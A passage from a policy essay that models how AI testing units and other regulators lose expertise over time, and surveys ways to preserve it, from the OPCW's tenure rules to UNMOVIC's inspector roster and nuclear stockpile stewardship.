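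Methods also eventually become outdated. Cotra wonders whether a time horizon means much for work that takes several weeks, because people can usually split that work into shorter tasks. A colleague has suggested measuring how long a whole team would need to do the work.

Other knowledge depends little on any particular model, so most of it stays useful when a new one is released. Investigators know how to secure a company's records before anyone deletes them, lawyers know how to draft obligations that companies can't easily evade, and duty officers know who can authorise an emergency order at night. Similarly, the New START negotiators could still draw on a treaty that was 18 years old.

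Verification design is harder to classify. Inspections and data exchanges are old techniques, and an inspector's skills might last for decades. But a treaty must also specify what to inspect, and that choice might become irrelevant in a few years. Many proposals for limiting AI would monitor large computing clusters, on the assumption that nobody could build a dangerous system without one. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) argues that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for such proposals, since unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough. A reply notes that Anthropic described only most of its models for the year, so the strongest may have used more computation. This is a short exchange, not a study, but it identifies a real weakness in these proposals.

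### Adding obsolescence to the estimate

The earlier adjustment rule covers fading skills and departures. With obsolescence included, it becomes

yearly retained share = r × s × [p + (1 − p) × g]

The bracket gives the share of knowledge left after departures. Staff who stay account for p, and the body keeps a fraction g of what the others knew. The estimate below uses these values for a testing unit:

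| Input | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | Share of knowledge still relevant after a year | 0.7 | A guess, guided by the working lives of tests |
| s | Share of their skill that stayers retain | 0.9 | Car-parts suppliers, adjusted for assumed turnover |
| p | Share of staff who stay | 0.8 | Illustrative, but any body can measure its own |
| g | Share of leavers' knowledge that the body keeps | 0.4 | A guess |

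An r of 0.7 means half of the knowledge goes out of date in just under two years. The knowledge lasts longer than the tests themselves because testers reuse methods from one test to the next. If half of what a team knew had become irrelevant during the 18 months that SWE-bench Verified lasted, r would be 0.63.

The value for s has only modest support. It comes from firms whose products also changed, so it may already include a little obsolescence, in which case multiplying by r would count some of the loss twice. For p, an analyst should use the body's own personnel records, again weighting people by experience. A value of 0.8 is within the range for senior officials in British departments. The evidence for g is the weakest. Ambulance companies kept almost nothing of a leaver's experience after a year, but testers leave code and reports behind, so 0.4 assumes reasonably good records.

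### A testing unit with no work

Suppose a unit gains no new experience because ministers move its work elsewhere or AI companies stop giving it access. The bracket comes to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.88. Multiplying by 0.9 for fading skills gives 0.79, and multiplying by 0.7 for obsolescence gives 0.55. The unit therefore keeps 55% of its testing knowledge after one year and 17% after three, a half-life of about 14 months.

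Without obsolescence, the half-life would be about three years. Reducing turnover would make much less difference. Keeping 95% of the unit's staff each year instead of 80% would raise the half-life only from 14 months to 17. Even if nobody left and no skills faded, half of the testing knowledge would be useless within two years.

The half-life depends little on the guess about how much of leavers' knowledge the unit keeps. It would be 12 months if the unit kept none and 16 or 17 months if it kept 80%. It depends far more on r, which may be falling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If testing knowledge also went out of date twice as fast, r would fall from 0.7 to 0.49 and the half-life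 to about nine months. Across METR's plausible range, the half-life would be between 6 and 12 months.

That adjustment is open to doubt because faster progress may not make testers' knowledge go out of date at the same pace, and the tests behind the 0.7 estimate stopped being useful partly during the period of faster progress. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

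### Knowledge that dates slowly

For investigation and legal drafting, suppose that 95% of the knowledge is still relevant after a year and leave the other inputs unchanged. The unit then keeps 75% after one year and 43% after three, and the half-life is 29 months. Removing one cause of loss at a time shows which matters most:

| | Half-life of testing knowledge (r = 0.7) | Half-life of slow-dating knowledge (r = 0.95) |
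|---|---|---|
| All three causes of loss | 14 months | 29 months |
| No obsolescence | 36 months | 36 months |
| No fading of skills | 17 months | 46 months |
| No departures | 18 months | 53 months |

Obsolescence is the largest cause of lost testing knowledge, so paying testers to stay doesn't address the main problem if they have no current models to study. Other expertise, such as that of investigators and lawyers, is lost mostly through departures. Retaining these staff is the best way to preserve what they know, and good handovers matter more for them than for testers. The half-life of their knowledge is 22 months if the body keeps none of what departing staff knew, and 42 months if it keeps 80%.

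Most regulators need both kinds of knowledge. A regulator that started with equal amounts of each would have about 30% of the total left after three idle years, and roughly 70% of what remained would be the kind that dates slowly. It could still open an investigation and write to the company in proper legal form, but it would be much less able to tell whether the company's technical answer was true.

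Crisis procedures are one of two kinds of knowledge that fit the slow-dating estimate badly. They stay relevant for years, but people forget them quickly without practice. The half-life of 6.5 months for accuracy in physical procedures gives an s of only about 0.28 over a year. If that applied to an emergency drill, the overall half-life would be under six months, far shorter than for testing knowledge.

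Working relationships can also disappear quickly, because they depend on both people staying in post. Suppose that 80% of an agency's staff and 80% of their contacts in companies and foreign ministries stay each year, and that a relationship ends when either person leaves. If relationships also fade a little for lack of contact, their half-life is about 15 months. Here r measures turnover in other organisations, which the agency can't control.

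### The chance of abolition

The estimates so far assume that the unit survives. Past closures of US government agencies suggest a closure risk of nearly 5% a year. Ten percent is a reasonable guess for an AI institute that has no statute establishing it and could lose its political support at the next election. The unit has an 86% chance of lasting three years if the annual risk is 5%, and a 73% chance if it is 10%.

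If a unit had a 10% chance of being closed each year, and closure destroyed all its knowledge, the average half-life of knowledge that dates slowly would fall from 29 months to 21. The half-life of testing knowledge would fall only from 14 months to 12, because more of it would have become useless before the unit closed. These averages are useful to a foundation or treasury that funds many such units, but for a single institute it is more useful to separate the risk of closure from the loss of knowledge. The institute has a 73% chance of still existing in three years, and if it does, it will have 43% of its slow-dating knowledge left.

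### Losses that overlap or come suddenly

The formula multiplies the causes of loss as if they were independent, but they often aren't. People whose knowledge is most current have the best job offers elsewhere, so they may be more likely to leave. If the 20% of testers who leave hold 40% of the knowledge that will still matter next year, the bracket falls from 0.88 to 0.76, and the half-life of testing knowledge falls from 14 months to 11. If the leavers are people who stopped following the field and hold only 10% of that knowledge, the half-life is 16 months. Managers can't tell from a staff list which of these is happening, but they could ask which current systems each leaver understood.

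Idleness also raises turnover and the risk of closure, so using average rates for an idle unit would make its prospects look better than they are.

Obsolescence is also less regular than a yearly rate implies. If a change in technology every two years made half of the testers' knowledge irrelevant, the long-run result would be almost the same as with an r of 0.7. But after one idle year, the unit would have 79% of its testing knowledge if the change had not yet happened and about 40% if it had, while the formula gives 55% in both cases. An analyst who needs an estimate for a particular date should therefore look at what has changed since the unit last did real work, and use the yearly rate only for longer plans.

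### Whether rapid change keeps people in practice

Rapid change has the advantage of helping testers keep their skills, because a team that must replace its tests every few months regularly practises designing them. If s is set to 1 for an active team and turnover stays the same as before, the team retains 62% of its testing knowledge and 84% of its knowledge that goes out of date slowly each year.

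Under the knowledge-stock rule, a team that gains one unit of experience a year levels off at about 2.6 units of testing knowledge and about 6.1 units of knowledge that dates more slowly. Three years of steady work would bring it to 77% of its ceiling for testing but only 42% for the slower-dating knowledge. The British and American institutes are about three years old, so their youth holds them back slightly in testing and more in everything else. Older agencies have long experience of investigations but may not understand current models.

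Testing knowledge is also easier to rebuild. After an idle year, a team that had reached its ceilings would need about three years of normal work to restore its testing knowledge to within 10% of the old level, compared with five years for knowledge that goes out of date slowly. Hiring testers directly from AI companies would make testing knowledge recover faster. AI tools might help too. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, researchers working with AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, while human reviewers identified 249.

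This protection lasts only while the work continues. As with the paramedics, it may also cover only the skills people practise. For example, a team that examines a new model every week may never rehearse its response to an incident. Fast change slows forgetting in a busy testing team, but it makes a long break from the work more damaging.

### When a body should drop what it knows

The formula values outdated knowledge at zero, but it sometimes does harm. For example, an agency that still trusted SWE-bench Verified could mistake a model's familiarity with the questions for an advance in ability. Suppose outdated knowledge does half as much harm as the same amount of current knowledge does good. After one idle year, the testing unit's current knowledge equals 55% of its original stock, and its outdated knowledge equals 24%. If staff use both, the net value is about 44% of the original. If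 they stopped using the outdated knowledge, the value would return to 55% without any new training.

People find this hard, especially if their reputation rests on the old method. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that designers decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test, for example once it can no longer tell the best models apart. The same approach would suit a legal threshold. The rule could set a review date and name the official who must then either justify keeping the number or change it.

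A body that drops an old method should still keep its records. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro well because it knew how the previous test had gone wrong. Old techniques can also become useful again, as loss-sharing did for the US bank regulator after 2008. Akhtar and colleagues warn that a test on which every model does equally badly may become informative again when a new type of model appears. A body should stop using such a test to make decisions, but keep the questions, the results and a note of why it stopped.

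## Keeping experts and their posts between crises

An institution can retire an outdated test only if it still employs someone who understands why the test stopped working. Whether a government still has access to such experts after quiet years depends on where it places them, what legal status their posts have, how long they may serve, and whether it can recall them after they leave.

### A separate agency or a bureau inside a department

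Several people have asked the United States to recreate ACDA, the arms control agency it closed in 1999. Goodby and Koplow (2021), in *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization*, proposed a Cooperative Threat Reduction Agency that could also advise on cyber weapons and AI. They argue that the State and Defense departments move career officials through very different jobs, which gives them a broad view but little depth, while a specialist agency can recruit, train and promote people who want to spend their working lives on one subject. ACDA also brought in chemists, biologists and physicists from universities for renewable two-year stints.

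Bringing back a US arms control agency would cost little by military standards. Paul Bracken, a Yale professor, wrote in The Hill's *Bring back the Arms Control Agency* that the United States could pay for it by buying 599 new missiles instead of 600.

Michael Krepon, who joined ACDA under President Carter and lost his job there when Reagan took office, disagreed. In Arms Control Wonk's *Restoring U.S. Arms Control Expertise* (2020), he argued that independence had made the agency a target. After the first strategic arms agreements of 1972, 17 of its top 20 officials left. Later administrations that disliked arms control filled the agency with people who opposed its purpose. Krepon expected the same to happen to a new agency, if Congress agreed to create one at all. He preferred to hire specialists at the State Department, but admitted that a hostile president could undo that too.

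Arguing about an agency's structure can also delay its work. Krepon recalls that the Clinton administration took most of its first year to decide whether to keep ACDA, and nominated nobody for the agency's senior posts in the meantime. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention stalled.

Goodby and Koplow also describe repeated purges at ACDA, so the two sides agree on much of the history. They disagree about which kind of loss is worse. A separate agency loses experts to turnover more slowly because it offers them a career, and its specialists can't move into other work within it, but an opponent can remove most of the expertise at once. Experts inside a department are harder to attack, but it is easier to deprive them of resources without attracting attention, as happened to the State Department's Russia negotiators in 2005.

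ACDA recovered within a few years of the 1970s purge, which counts in favour of a separate agency. But comparing it with the State Department after 1999 is not a fair test of the two structures, because the government still had major negotiations to conduct in the 1970s and the department's negotiators had few.

The warning signs also differ between a separate agency and a department. At an agency, the sign is that senior posts stay empty or go to acting heads, as happened at ACDA two years before it closed. In a department, someone has to count the filled posts on each subject, because the total can hold steady while one subject loses staff.

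An AI body also has to compete with company salaries, and independence can help. American bank regulators such as the FDIC set their own pay scales, separate from the ordinary civil service one. An AI agency with that power could narrow the pay gap with industry, but not close it. However, a government can also give a bureau special hiring powers. Krepon got his job because Congress had let the Carter administration recruit arms control specialists outside the usual procedures. A small AI institute with few political allies is probably safer inside a technical agency, with its own budget line and hiring powers, than on its own. The government should also employ some AI specialists elsewhere, so that one purge cannot remove them all.

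### What a founding law can protect

ACDA's founding law made its director the principal adviser on arms control to both the president and the secretary of state. Goodby and Koplow say this guaranteed the agency "a seat at the table" and gave its staff more weight in arguments with larger departments. The law also prevented a president from closing the agency by order. The agency's structure survived the purges of the 1970s and 1980s, so new directors could rebuild on it.

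The law did not require a president to appoint a director who believed in arms control, to listen to that director, or to keep the experts who worked under the director. The laws behind the Office of Technology Assessment and the State Department office that the 2025 layoffs emptied had the same weakness. A founding law therefore slows the loss of expertise from closure and reorganisation, but does much less to slow the loss from turnover.

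Legislators could also use the law to give the body its own income, require the department to publish the number of specialists in post each year, or set a minimum number. None of these measures guarantees that specialists will be kept. The FDIC is funded by bank premiums rather than by Congress, and it still made deep cuts in 2025. A department can meet a minimum by moving generalists into specialist posts. The annual count would at least show a widening gap between the posts a law authorises and the people who fill them, which is the earliest sign that the protection is failing.

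A law for an AI body should describe its task, such as testing the most capable models, and leave the methods and thresholds to rules that officials can change quickly. It could also give testers a right to examine unreleased models from every company, which would help with recruitment. Companies can pay more than a government, but they can't let researchers study all their rivals' systems, and some people will accept lower pay for that chance, at least for a few years.

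### When the rules force experts out

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that countries comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nearly all its professional staff, including inspectors, must leave after seven years. Its language staff, such as interpreters, are exempt and may serve for decades, according to Gordon and Ward Neiman (2023), *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy*.

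Governments set such limits to stop an international secretariat from becoming a closed bureaucracy, to bring in people with recent experience in industry or the armed forces, and to give more countries a turn at the posts.

Seven-year terms cause a greater loss of expertise than their length suggests. If the OPCW hired steadily and everyone served a full term, one-seventh of the staff would leave each year. They would take about 29% of the staff's experience at the organisation with them, because each leaver would have seven years' experience there and the average colleague three and a half. Under the adjustment rule for turnover set out earlier, the organisation would keep about 77% of its knowledge stock each year if leavers handed over half of what they knew, and 64% if they handed over nothing. This estimate ignores what recruits learned in earlier jobs, and it exaggerates the loss for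 routine inspections, which keep people in practice.

It fits the rarer work better. Any member state of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of another member's sites at short notice. In July, the OPCW (2025) noted that no state had requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. Four full generations of inspectors could have come and gone in those 28 years without carrying one out.

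*Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015) found that many people with key roles in the 2013–2014 mission to remove Syria's chemical weapons had already left. The review was written for the OPCW and based on a staff survey and interviews. The mission had relied heavily on individuals who improvised outside the normal structure, so losing them did more harm. Trapp thought better records would help only "to a degree" and wanted a permanent core of staff in the most important jobs.

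*Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (2017), a study by the Dutch think tank Clingendael, mentioned the continuous turnover of experts but observed that there had been little vocal concern about it. In 2023 alone, 35 inspectors reached the end of their terms, 21 of them team leaders, according to OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). The pandemic had reduced the number of inspections, so the junior inspectors who might have replaced them had less field experience than usual.

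A fixed limit also means that a burst of hiring leads to a burst of departures seven years later. Managers can anticipate this by listing when contracts end and checking how many team leaders are due to leave in the same year.

The member states have responded with a series of exceptions. The first was OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014). The OPCW (2023) later allowed some current staff to stay longer, and the OPCW (2025) opened a wider route back in March:

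| Agreed | Who may stay or return | For how long | Most at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Former inspectors, after a year away | Up to 3 years | 20% of inspectors |
| November 2023 | Current staff at the end of their term | Up to three 1-year extensions | 10 posts |
| November 2024 | Former inspectors, after a break of no set length | Up to 3 years, once only | 20% of inspector posts |
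| March 2025 | Former staff, normally after 3 years away | One more 7-year term | 20 posts |

OPCW members called the 2014 decision on rehiring an exceptional measure, then renewed it four times. By 2024 they described rehiring as a "critical operational requirement". This is good evidence that the tenure limit deprives the organisation of expertise it needs, because the governments that wrote the rule would have preferred to avoid the embarrassment of working around it. The OPCW has never tried a career service, so the renewals don't prove that one would do better.

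The wider exceptions took years to agree because there was a fair objection to them. Gordon and Ward Neiman, the ambassadors who led the 2023 talks, report that most delegations supported modest changes, but some opposed general rehiring because it might further disadvantage regions that already had few staff. Former OPCW staff come disproportionately from the countries it hired from most in the past, so rehiring them leaves fewer posts for everyone else. The 2025 decision tries to limit this by capping the number of returners and letting each person return only once.

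An AI body might do better with different term limits for different jobs. Testing knowledge goes out of date quickly, so the body could hire testers from companies on three-year contracts, then replace them with people whose knowledge is current. It would also compete less directly with industry, since it would ask testers to accept lower pay for three years instead of a whole career. Investigators, lawyers and the people who manage relationships with companies should have permanent posts, because the body loses their knowledge mainly when they leave.

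Short contracts, like the OPCW's tenure limit, carry the risk that people near the end of their term start thinking about their next employer. A tester who hopes to join an AI company may be lenient with it. A waiting period before such moves would reduce the temptation but also deter some recruits, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### A trained reserve: the UN's inspectors for Iraq

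If an institution cannot employ enough specialists, it can train people who have jobs elsewhere. The United Nations did this for weapons inspections in Iraq. Its inspectors left the country in December 1998, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. In December 1999 the Security Council created a new inspectorate, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), without knowing whether Iraq would ever let it in.

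UNMOVIC kept a core staff in New York and ran month-long courses for outside experts. In May, UNMOVIC (2002) reported that five courses had produced a roster of about 230 people, more than 80 of whom had gone on to specialised training. By the end of November the roster had 267 names and the core had 73 professional staff, according to UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002).

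The wait ended that autumn:

- **16 September 2002:** Iraq said that inspectors could return.
- **8 November:** The Security Council gave them stronger powers and 45 days to start.
- **25 November:** The first 11 inspectors arrived, all of them from the core staff.
- **27 November:** They began inspecting, 19 days after the Council's vote.
- **28 December:** UNMOVIC had 99 inspectors in Iraq, according to the IAEA (2002), the UN's nuclear agency.

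UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) records that UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites by the end of February 2003. UNMOVIC reached full strength far faster than the FDIC did after 2008, though it needed only about a twentieth as many people.

UNMOVIC had some advantages that other reserves will lack. It was preparing for one country, and its predecessor had already inspected many of the sites. The core staff had spent the wait analysing old records and listing unanswered questions. Iraq's September letter gave two months' warning, which UNMOVIC used to train another 54 people. A quick start does not show that the inspectors were good at their work, but American-led teams that searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons that the inspectors had missed.

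UNMOVIC's inspectors withdrew from Iraq just before the invasion in March 2003 and never went back. Most of the roster was still willing to serve that year, according to UN News' *Iraq*. UNMOVIC stayed open for four more years, on a budget that the Arms Control Association put at about $12 million a year. That paid for 60 headquarters staff and a roster of 383, including 33 who already worked in New York. The budget comes to about $34,000 a year for each of the 350 outsiders, including all headquarters costs. A full-time inspector would have cost several times as much.

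### What was left when the roster closed

By 2007 UNMOVIC still reported to the Security Council but had no substantial functions, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10*. Council members disagreed about whether to keep a roster of its experts. UNMOVIC kept training them almost to the end, and at the closing meeting its head told the UN Security Council (2007) about a recent course on petrochemical technology. The Council then voted 14 to none, with Russia abstaining, to end UNMOVIC's mandate immediately. The headline summary of the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) deals with the leftover money and control of the archives.

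The Acronym Institute had published two proposals for keeping UNMOVIC's experts together. One was for a small permanent body that could call on scientists from universities and biotechnology firms, because a standing staff would struggle to keep up with the life sciences. The other would have combined UNMOVIC's biological weapons experts with the UN's existing list of specialists for investigating alleged attacks. According to UN News' *Iraq*, UNMOVIC asked governments in its final report to find practical ways to preserve the expertise. In October, Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2007) still listed this as an open issue. The UN had meanwhile extended some staff contracts by three months for archiving.

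The UN kept the papers, videotapes, photographs and equipment under strict control. It also published UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a long history with a chapter in which the inspectors describe their own mistakes to help any future inspectorate. But the 350 outside experts were no longer an organised group, because nobody was still training them or checking whether they would come if called.

Six years later the UN needed chemical weapons inspectors for Syria. Åke Sellström, the scientist who led its 2013 investigation there, had worked for both Iraq inspectorates, so some of the expertise had survived in individuals. But Trapp found that the OPCW could not always hire the specialists it wanted for its own Syria mission, because so few existed outside the organisation. A living roster would have given it more candidates. Keeping all of UNMOVIC running until then would have cost about $72 million,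 and keeping only its chemical experts in training much less.

A reserve list of experts slows the loss of expertise through turnover, because people who leave the staff can stay on the list. It also gives an institution more people to call on in an emergency. The reserve fails when too many people on the list are no longer available because they have moved, retired or taken jobs with employers who won't release them. The institution should ask them at least once a year whether they are free, and a falling response rate is an early sign that the reserve is failing.

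A reserve of AI specialists would be cheap. If an institute trained 50 outside specialists for two weeks each year, it would be paying for 100 weeks of work, or just under two full-time jobs. Even at a pro rata salary of $500,000 a year, that would cost about $1 million, or roughly 7% of the American centre's funding in 2026. Specialists who work on current models all year also keep their own knowledge up to date, which a retired inspector cannot do.

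Many of the best candidates for an AI reserve work for the companies the institute would have to investigate. A company in trouble will need its own experts, and its rivals' staff should not see its secrets. The FDIC's plan to borrow bank supervisors failed for a similar reason. The reserve should therefore draw mainly on universities, nonprofit evaluators and former officials, and settle security clearances and conflicts of interest before a crisis.

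### Letting former staff return

Making it easy for former staff to come back costs even less, and the FDIC did this for its retirees before the 2008 crisis. The State Department has no such arrangement for the diplomats it dismissed in 2025, but a bill in Congress would let foreign service officers whom the Trump administration pushed out rejoin without retaking the entrance test (Newhouse, 2026, *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say US is paying the price*).

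The bill would remove a nuisance, since it makes little sense for a diplomat with 20 years' experience to retake the entrance exam. But it would help few of the people laid off in July 2025. About 1,100 of them were civil servants, who never took that exam, and fewer than 250 were foreign service officers. Many arms control specialists are civil servants. A right to apply also helps little if the department has abolished the post or the person has settled into another career.

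Rights to return lose value at a speed that depends on the job. With the inputs used earlier for skill decay and obsolescence, someone who does no relevant work after leaving would keep these shares of what they knew:

| Years away | Tester | Investigator or lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 40% | 73% |
| 5 | 10% | 46% |

The figures are based on rates for organisations, so they are rough for any one person. A tester who moves to an AI company, for example, may come back knowing more than before. The figures suggest that an AI body should keep its offer to investigators open for at least five years. It should ask former testers what they have done since they left. The arrangement has failed if the body announces posts for former staff and hardly anyone applies.

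### Experts whom governments do not employ

Universities, think tanks and charities can preserve expertise during years when a government has no use for it, as some did before New START. These outside organisations slow the country's loss of expertise from staff turnover, though not the loss to the agency that the people leave, and they survive a reorganisation that destroys a government office. They should also teach the next generation, but Bracken wrote that his students at Yale had not heard of the Cold War debates about new weapons, because American colleges now rarely teach arms control.

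Think tanks and university programmes are vulnerable to losing their funding. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, had supported work on nuclear risks since the 1980s and had become the field's biggest private funder, providing perhaps a third to a half of all foundation grants. In 2021 it announced that it would stop, and it made its last grants over the next two years. It had aimed to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, but an outside evaluation found no clear path to that goal. Think tanks and university programmes that had relied on the foundation had to find other donors or shrink.

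MacArthur was generous to the field for decades and gave notice before it left, but its reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants a charity to preserve expertise between crises. A funder who asks for measurable progress will find the least of it in quiet years, when governments also spend the least. Russia invaded Ukraine within a year of MacArthur's announcement, and nuclear risk was back in the news before the last grants had run out.

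Having more funders helps a good deal, even if they give no more money in total. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of leaving the field in a given year. An institute with one funder has a 10% chance of losing all its income that year. An institute with five equal funders who decide independently has less than a 1% chance of losing more than half. Real funders watch each other and often share advisers, so the true benefit is smaller. The figures to monitor are the largest donor's share of income and the date that donor's grant ends.

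AI evaluators have the same weakness, since a single grant maker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has supplied a large part of the charitable money for AI safety for most of the past decade. The embedded assessors could also lose access to the companies' models even if their funding were secure. Taking money from the companies would solve the funding problem but make the access problem worse.

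A government could make expertise less dependent on both ministers and donors by buying a fixed amount of testing from outside evaluators every year, whether or not it had an urgent question. Nonprofits can often pay more than the civil service and hire faster. The contract would give them an income that does not depend on a donor's strategy, and it could require them to keep copies of their methods with a public body. Ministers could still cancel the contract, probably more easily than they could close an office. The government would also need enough testers of its own to judge what it was buying, or it would have the same trouble the FDIC had with its contractors in 2008.

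## Keeping knowledge in use and testing what remains

Experts who stay in their jobs can still lose their skills if they never do the work. Exercises, experiments and trials can partly replace that work. They also reveal what an institution has forgotten while it still has time to relearn it. Realistic practice maintains skills and exposes gaps better than a tabletop discussion, but it costs more, and for some kinds of work the fully realistic version is banned.

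### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

American weapons designers have the most realistic substitute because they work on real warheads, although the United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992. Under the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which began in 1994, three national laboratories study how warheads age, design replacement parts and certify every year that the weapons would work. In a hydrodynamic experiment, they detonate the conventional explosives around a harmless stand-in for the plutonium core and photograph the implosion with X-rays. A subcritical experiment uses real plutonium, arranged so that it cannot sustain a chain reaction. Designers can predict the results with computer models beforehand, then check their predictions against what happens.

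Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026), in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?*, estimate that the stewardship programme employs about 8,100 scientists and 13,200 engineers. They want to shrink it because they think it feeds an arms race by teaching the laboratories more than explosive nuclear tests did. Scheber (2025), in *Responsive Infrastructure*, wants the United States to develop new warheads, but also counts the health of the laboratories as a success. The programme has probably preserved the science, since people with such different aims agree that it has.

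It did much less for manufacturing. In the early 1990s the Energy Department protected the laboratories at the expense of the factories, arguing that "the body will die without a head". The scientists had work that kept them in practice, but the people who made the parts did not. The United States made between 1,000 and 2,000 plutonium cores a year at the height of the Cold War, but it has had no production line for them since 1989, and its target of 80 a year has slipped from 2030 to about 2035.

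Scheber also doubts that stewardship teaches designers good judgement. Refurbishing an old warhead uses only some of their skills at a time, and nobody has taken a new design to a prototype for decades. In a 2015 assessment that Scheber co-wrote, an experienced designer warned that "the codes always lie", and newcomers who have seen few experiments may not notice where the computer models go wrong. One designer wanted about 12 hydrodynamic experiments a year, but the laboratories carried out four in the 2013 financial year and seven in 2014. A facility at Los Alamos carried out four in 2023, not counting any done elsewhere.

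The history of nuclear testing supports part of this criticism. The US National Academies found that most tests were for developing new designs, and that few of the designs tested were identical to warheads that entered the stockpile. Tests therefore gave designers regular practice at trying something new and finding out whether they were right. Stewardship replaces the data from those tests better than it replaces that practice. Losing the practice matters much less if the country only wants to maintain its existing warheads.

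Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in its defence legislation for 2016 to give designers new problems. The law (*50 U.S.C. § 2538b*) requires the government to transfer "direct experience" from one generation of designers to the next, and to demonstrate its abilities periodically, for example with prototypes and flight tests. This is sensible, because younger designers can make mistakes while older colleagues are still there to correct them. But Scheber complains that NNSA, the agency responsible, acknowledges the duty in its annual reports without listing any specific actions. Some of the work may be classified, so outsiders can't tell how much practice designers are getting.

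NNSA has planned more carefully for equipment than for people. Its 20-year plan lists 46 investments in scientific facilities, but GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) called for better planning for the workforce those facilities will need.

### Searching for explosions that never happened

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect a nuclear test. To confirm that a suspicious signal came from a test, it would send inspectors to search the area. It has never carried out a real inspection, because countries can request one only after the treaty enters into force, which has not happened. Instead, its inspectors practise the whole job in an Integrated Field Exercise, searching a real landscape for evidence that the organisers have planted.

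The organisation has held three such exercises, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. The Jordan exercise involved more than 200 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to IPS's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014). Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that the latest had about 250 participants and a similar amount of equipment, and was to run from 10 October to 20 November. Experts nominated by treaty members played the inspectors, and outside evaluators took part.

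*On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)* (Summers) describes a plan for the team to enter through the port of Walvis Bay, set up a base in the town of Swakopmund and receive support from headquarters in Vienna. The search area was about 900 square kilometres, close to the treaty's limit of 1,000. *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) gives the cost as N$150 million, or roughly US$9 million. A classroom course could teach people to use the detectors, but it could not test whether they could get 150 tonnes of equipment through a port and then run a search from a temporary base for weeks.

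The 2008 exercise exposed weaknesses in equipment, logistics and procedures. The organisation spent several years making improvements and ran three smaller exercises before going to Jordan. Lassina Zerbo, who led the organisation at the time and so was not a neutral judge, said afterwards that it had "mastered all components of the verification regime". Before the Namibian exercise, the organisation's director of inspections set a more modest aim, saying that the exercise should "highlight areas for improvement", according to the CTBTO. As of early December 2026, evaluators have had only two weeks since the exercise was scheduled to finish, so it is too soon to judge how the teams did.

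These exercises are weak evidence that the organisation could respond at short notice. Under the treaty, inspectors must arrive within six days of a request, but the exercise in Jordan took four years to prepare. A large planned exercise can show that people can do the job after long preparation, but testing whether they are ready now requires a surprise exercise.

The gaps between exercises are also too long to keep people in practice. The Namibian exercise was the CTBTO's first since 2014 (CTBTO, 2026). The organisation had planned to finish a 2022–2025 programme with a full-scale exercise (Summers, 2025, *OSI Integrated Field Exercise*), and Sri Lanka was the expected host (New Era, *Floyd reappointed as CTBTO executive secretary*). If inspectors kept 85% of their experience each year and had no other practice, they would have 14% of what they learned in Jordan left after 12 years, compared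 with 61% after three.

Training courses and smaller exercises will have reduced the loss, but they do not test everything at once. At the Namibian price, a full exercise every three years would cost about $3 million a year. Long gaps between exercises also make the lessons out of date. Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper* describes a study that used the first two exercises to make recommendations for the third. The study dates from 2025, 11 years after the more recent of the two.

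### Dismantling a pretend warhead

Britain and Norway practised a kind of inspection that no treaty yet requires. If countries ever agree to dismantle nuclear warheads under supervision, inspectors will need to be confident that an object is a warhead without learning how to build one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed members to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, so a British team could not show the Norwegians a real warhead. The two governments began working on the problem in 2007, with VERTIC, a nonprofit in London, as an independent observer.

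In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the British and Norwegians swapped roles. The Norwegians played a nuclear-armed country, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The inspectors followed the dismantlement of a mock bomb that contained a radioactive cobalt source instead of plutonium. The hosts limited where the inspectors could go and what they could see, while the inspectors used seals and other checks to make sure that nobody had replaced the bomb as it moved between rooms.

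The two countries also built an "information barrier" together, a detector that measures the radiation from a closed container but shows only a red or green light. Inspectors therefore learn only whether the contents meet an agreed standard. Building it jointly mattered because each side would have distrusted a device the other had made alone.

The trials gave both countries experience they could not have gained from real inspections, because there were none. The role swap was especially useful for the British, who would host any real inspection and could now see how little their restrictions left an inspector to work with. The United States and Sweden joined them for another exercise at a British air base in 2017.

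Still, an exercise between friendly countries with a pretend bomb cannot show whether inspectors would catch a determined cheat. The countries also did not find a way to prove that the first object handed over is a real weapon. Two governments could rehearse an inspection of a large AI computing cluster in the same way, years before any agreement requires one. They would learn which information companies refuse to reveal, and whether inspectors can do without it.

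### Exercise Cygnus and the lessons Britain left unused

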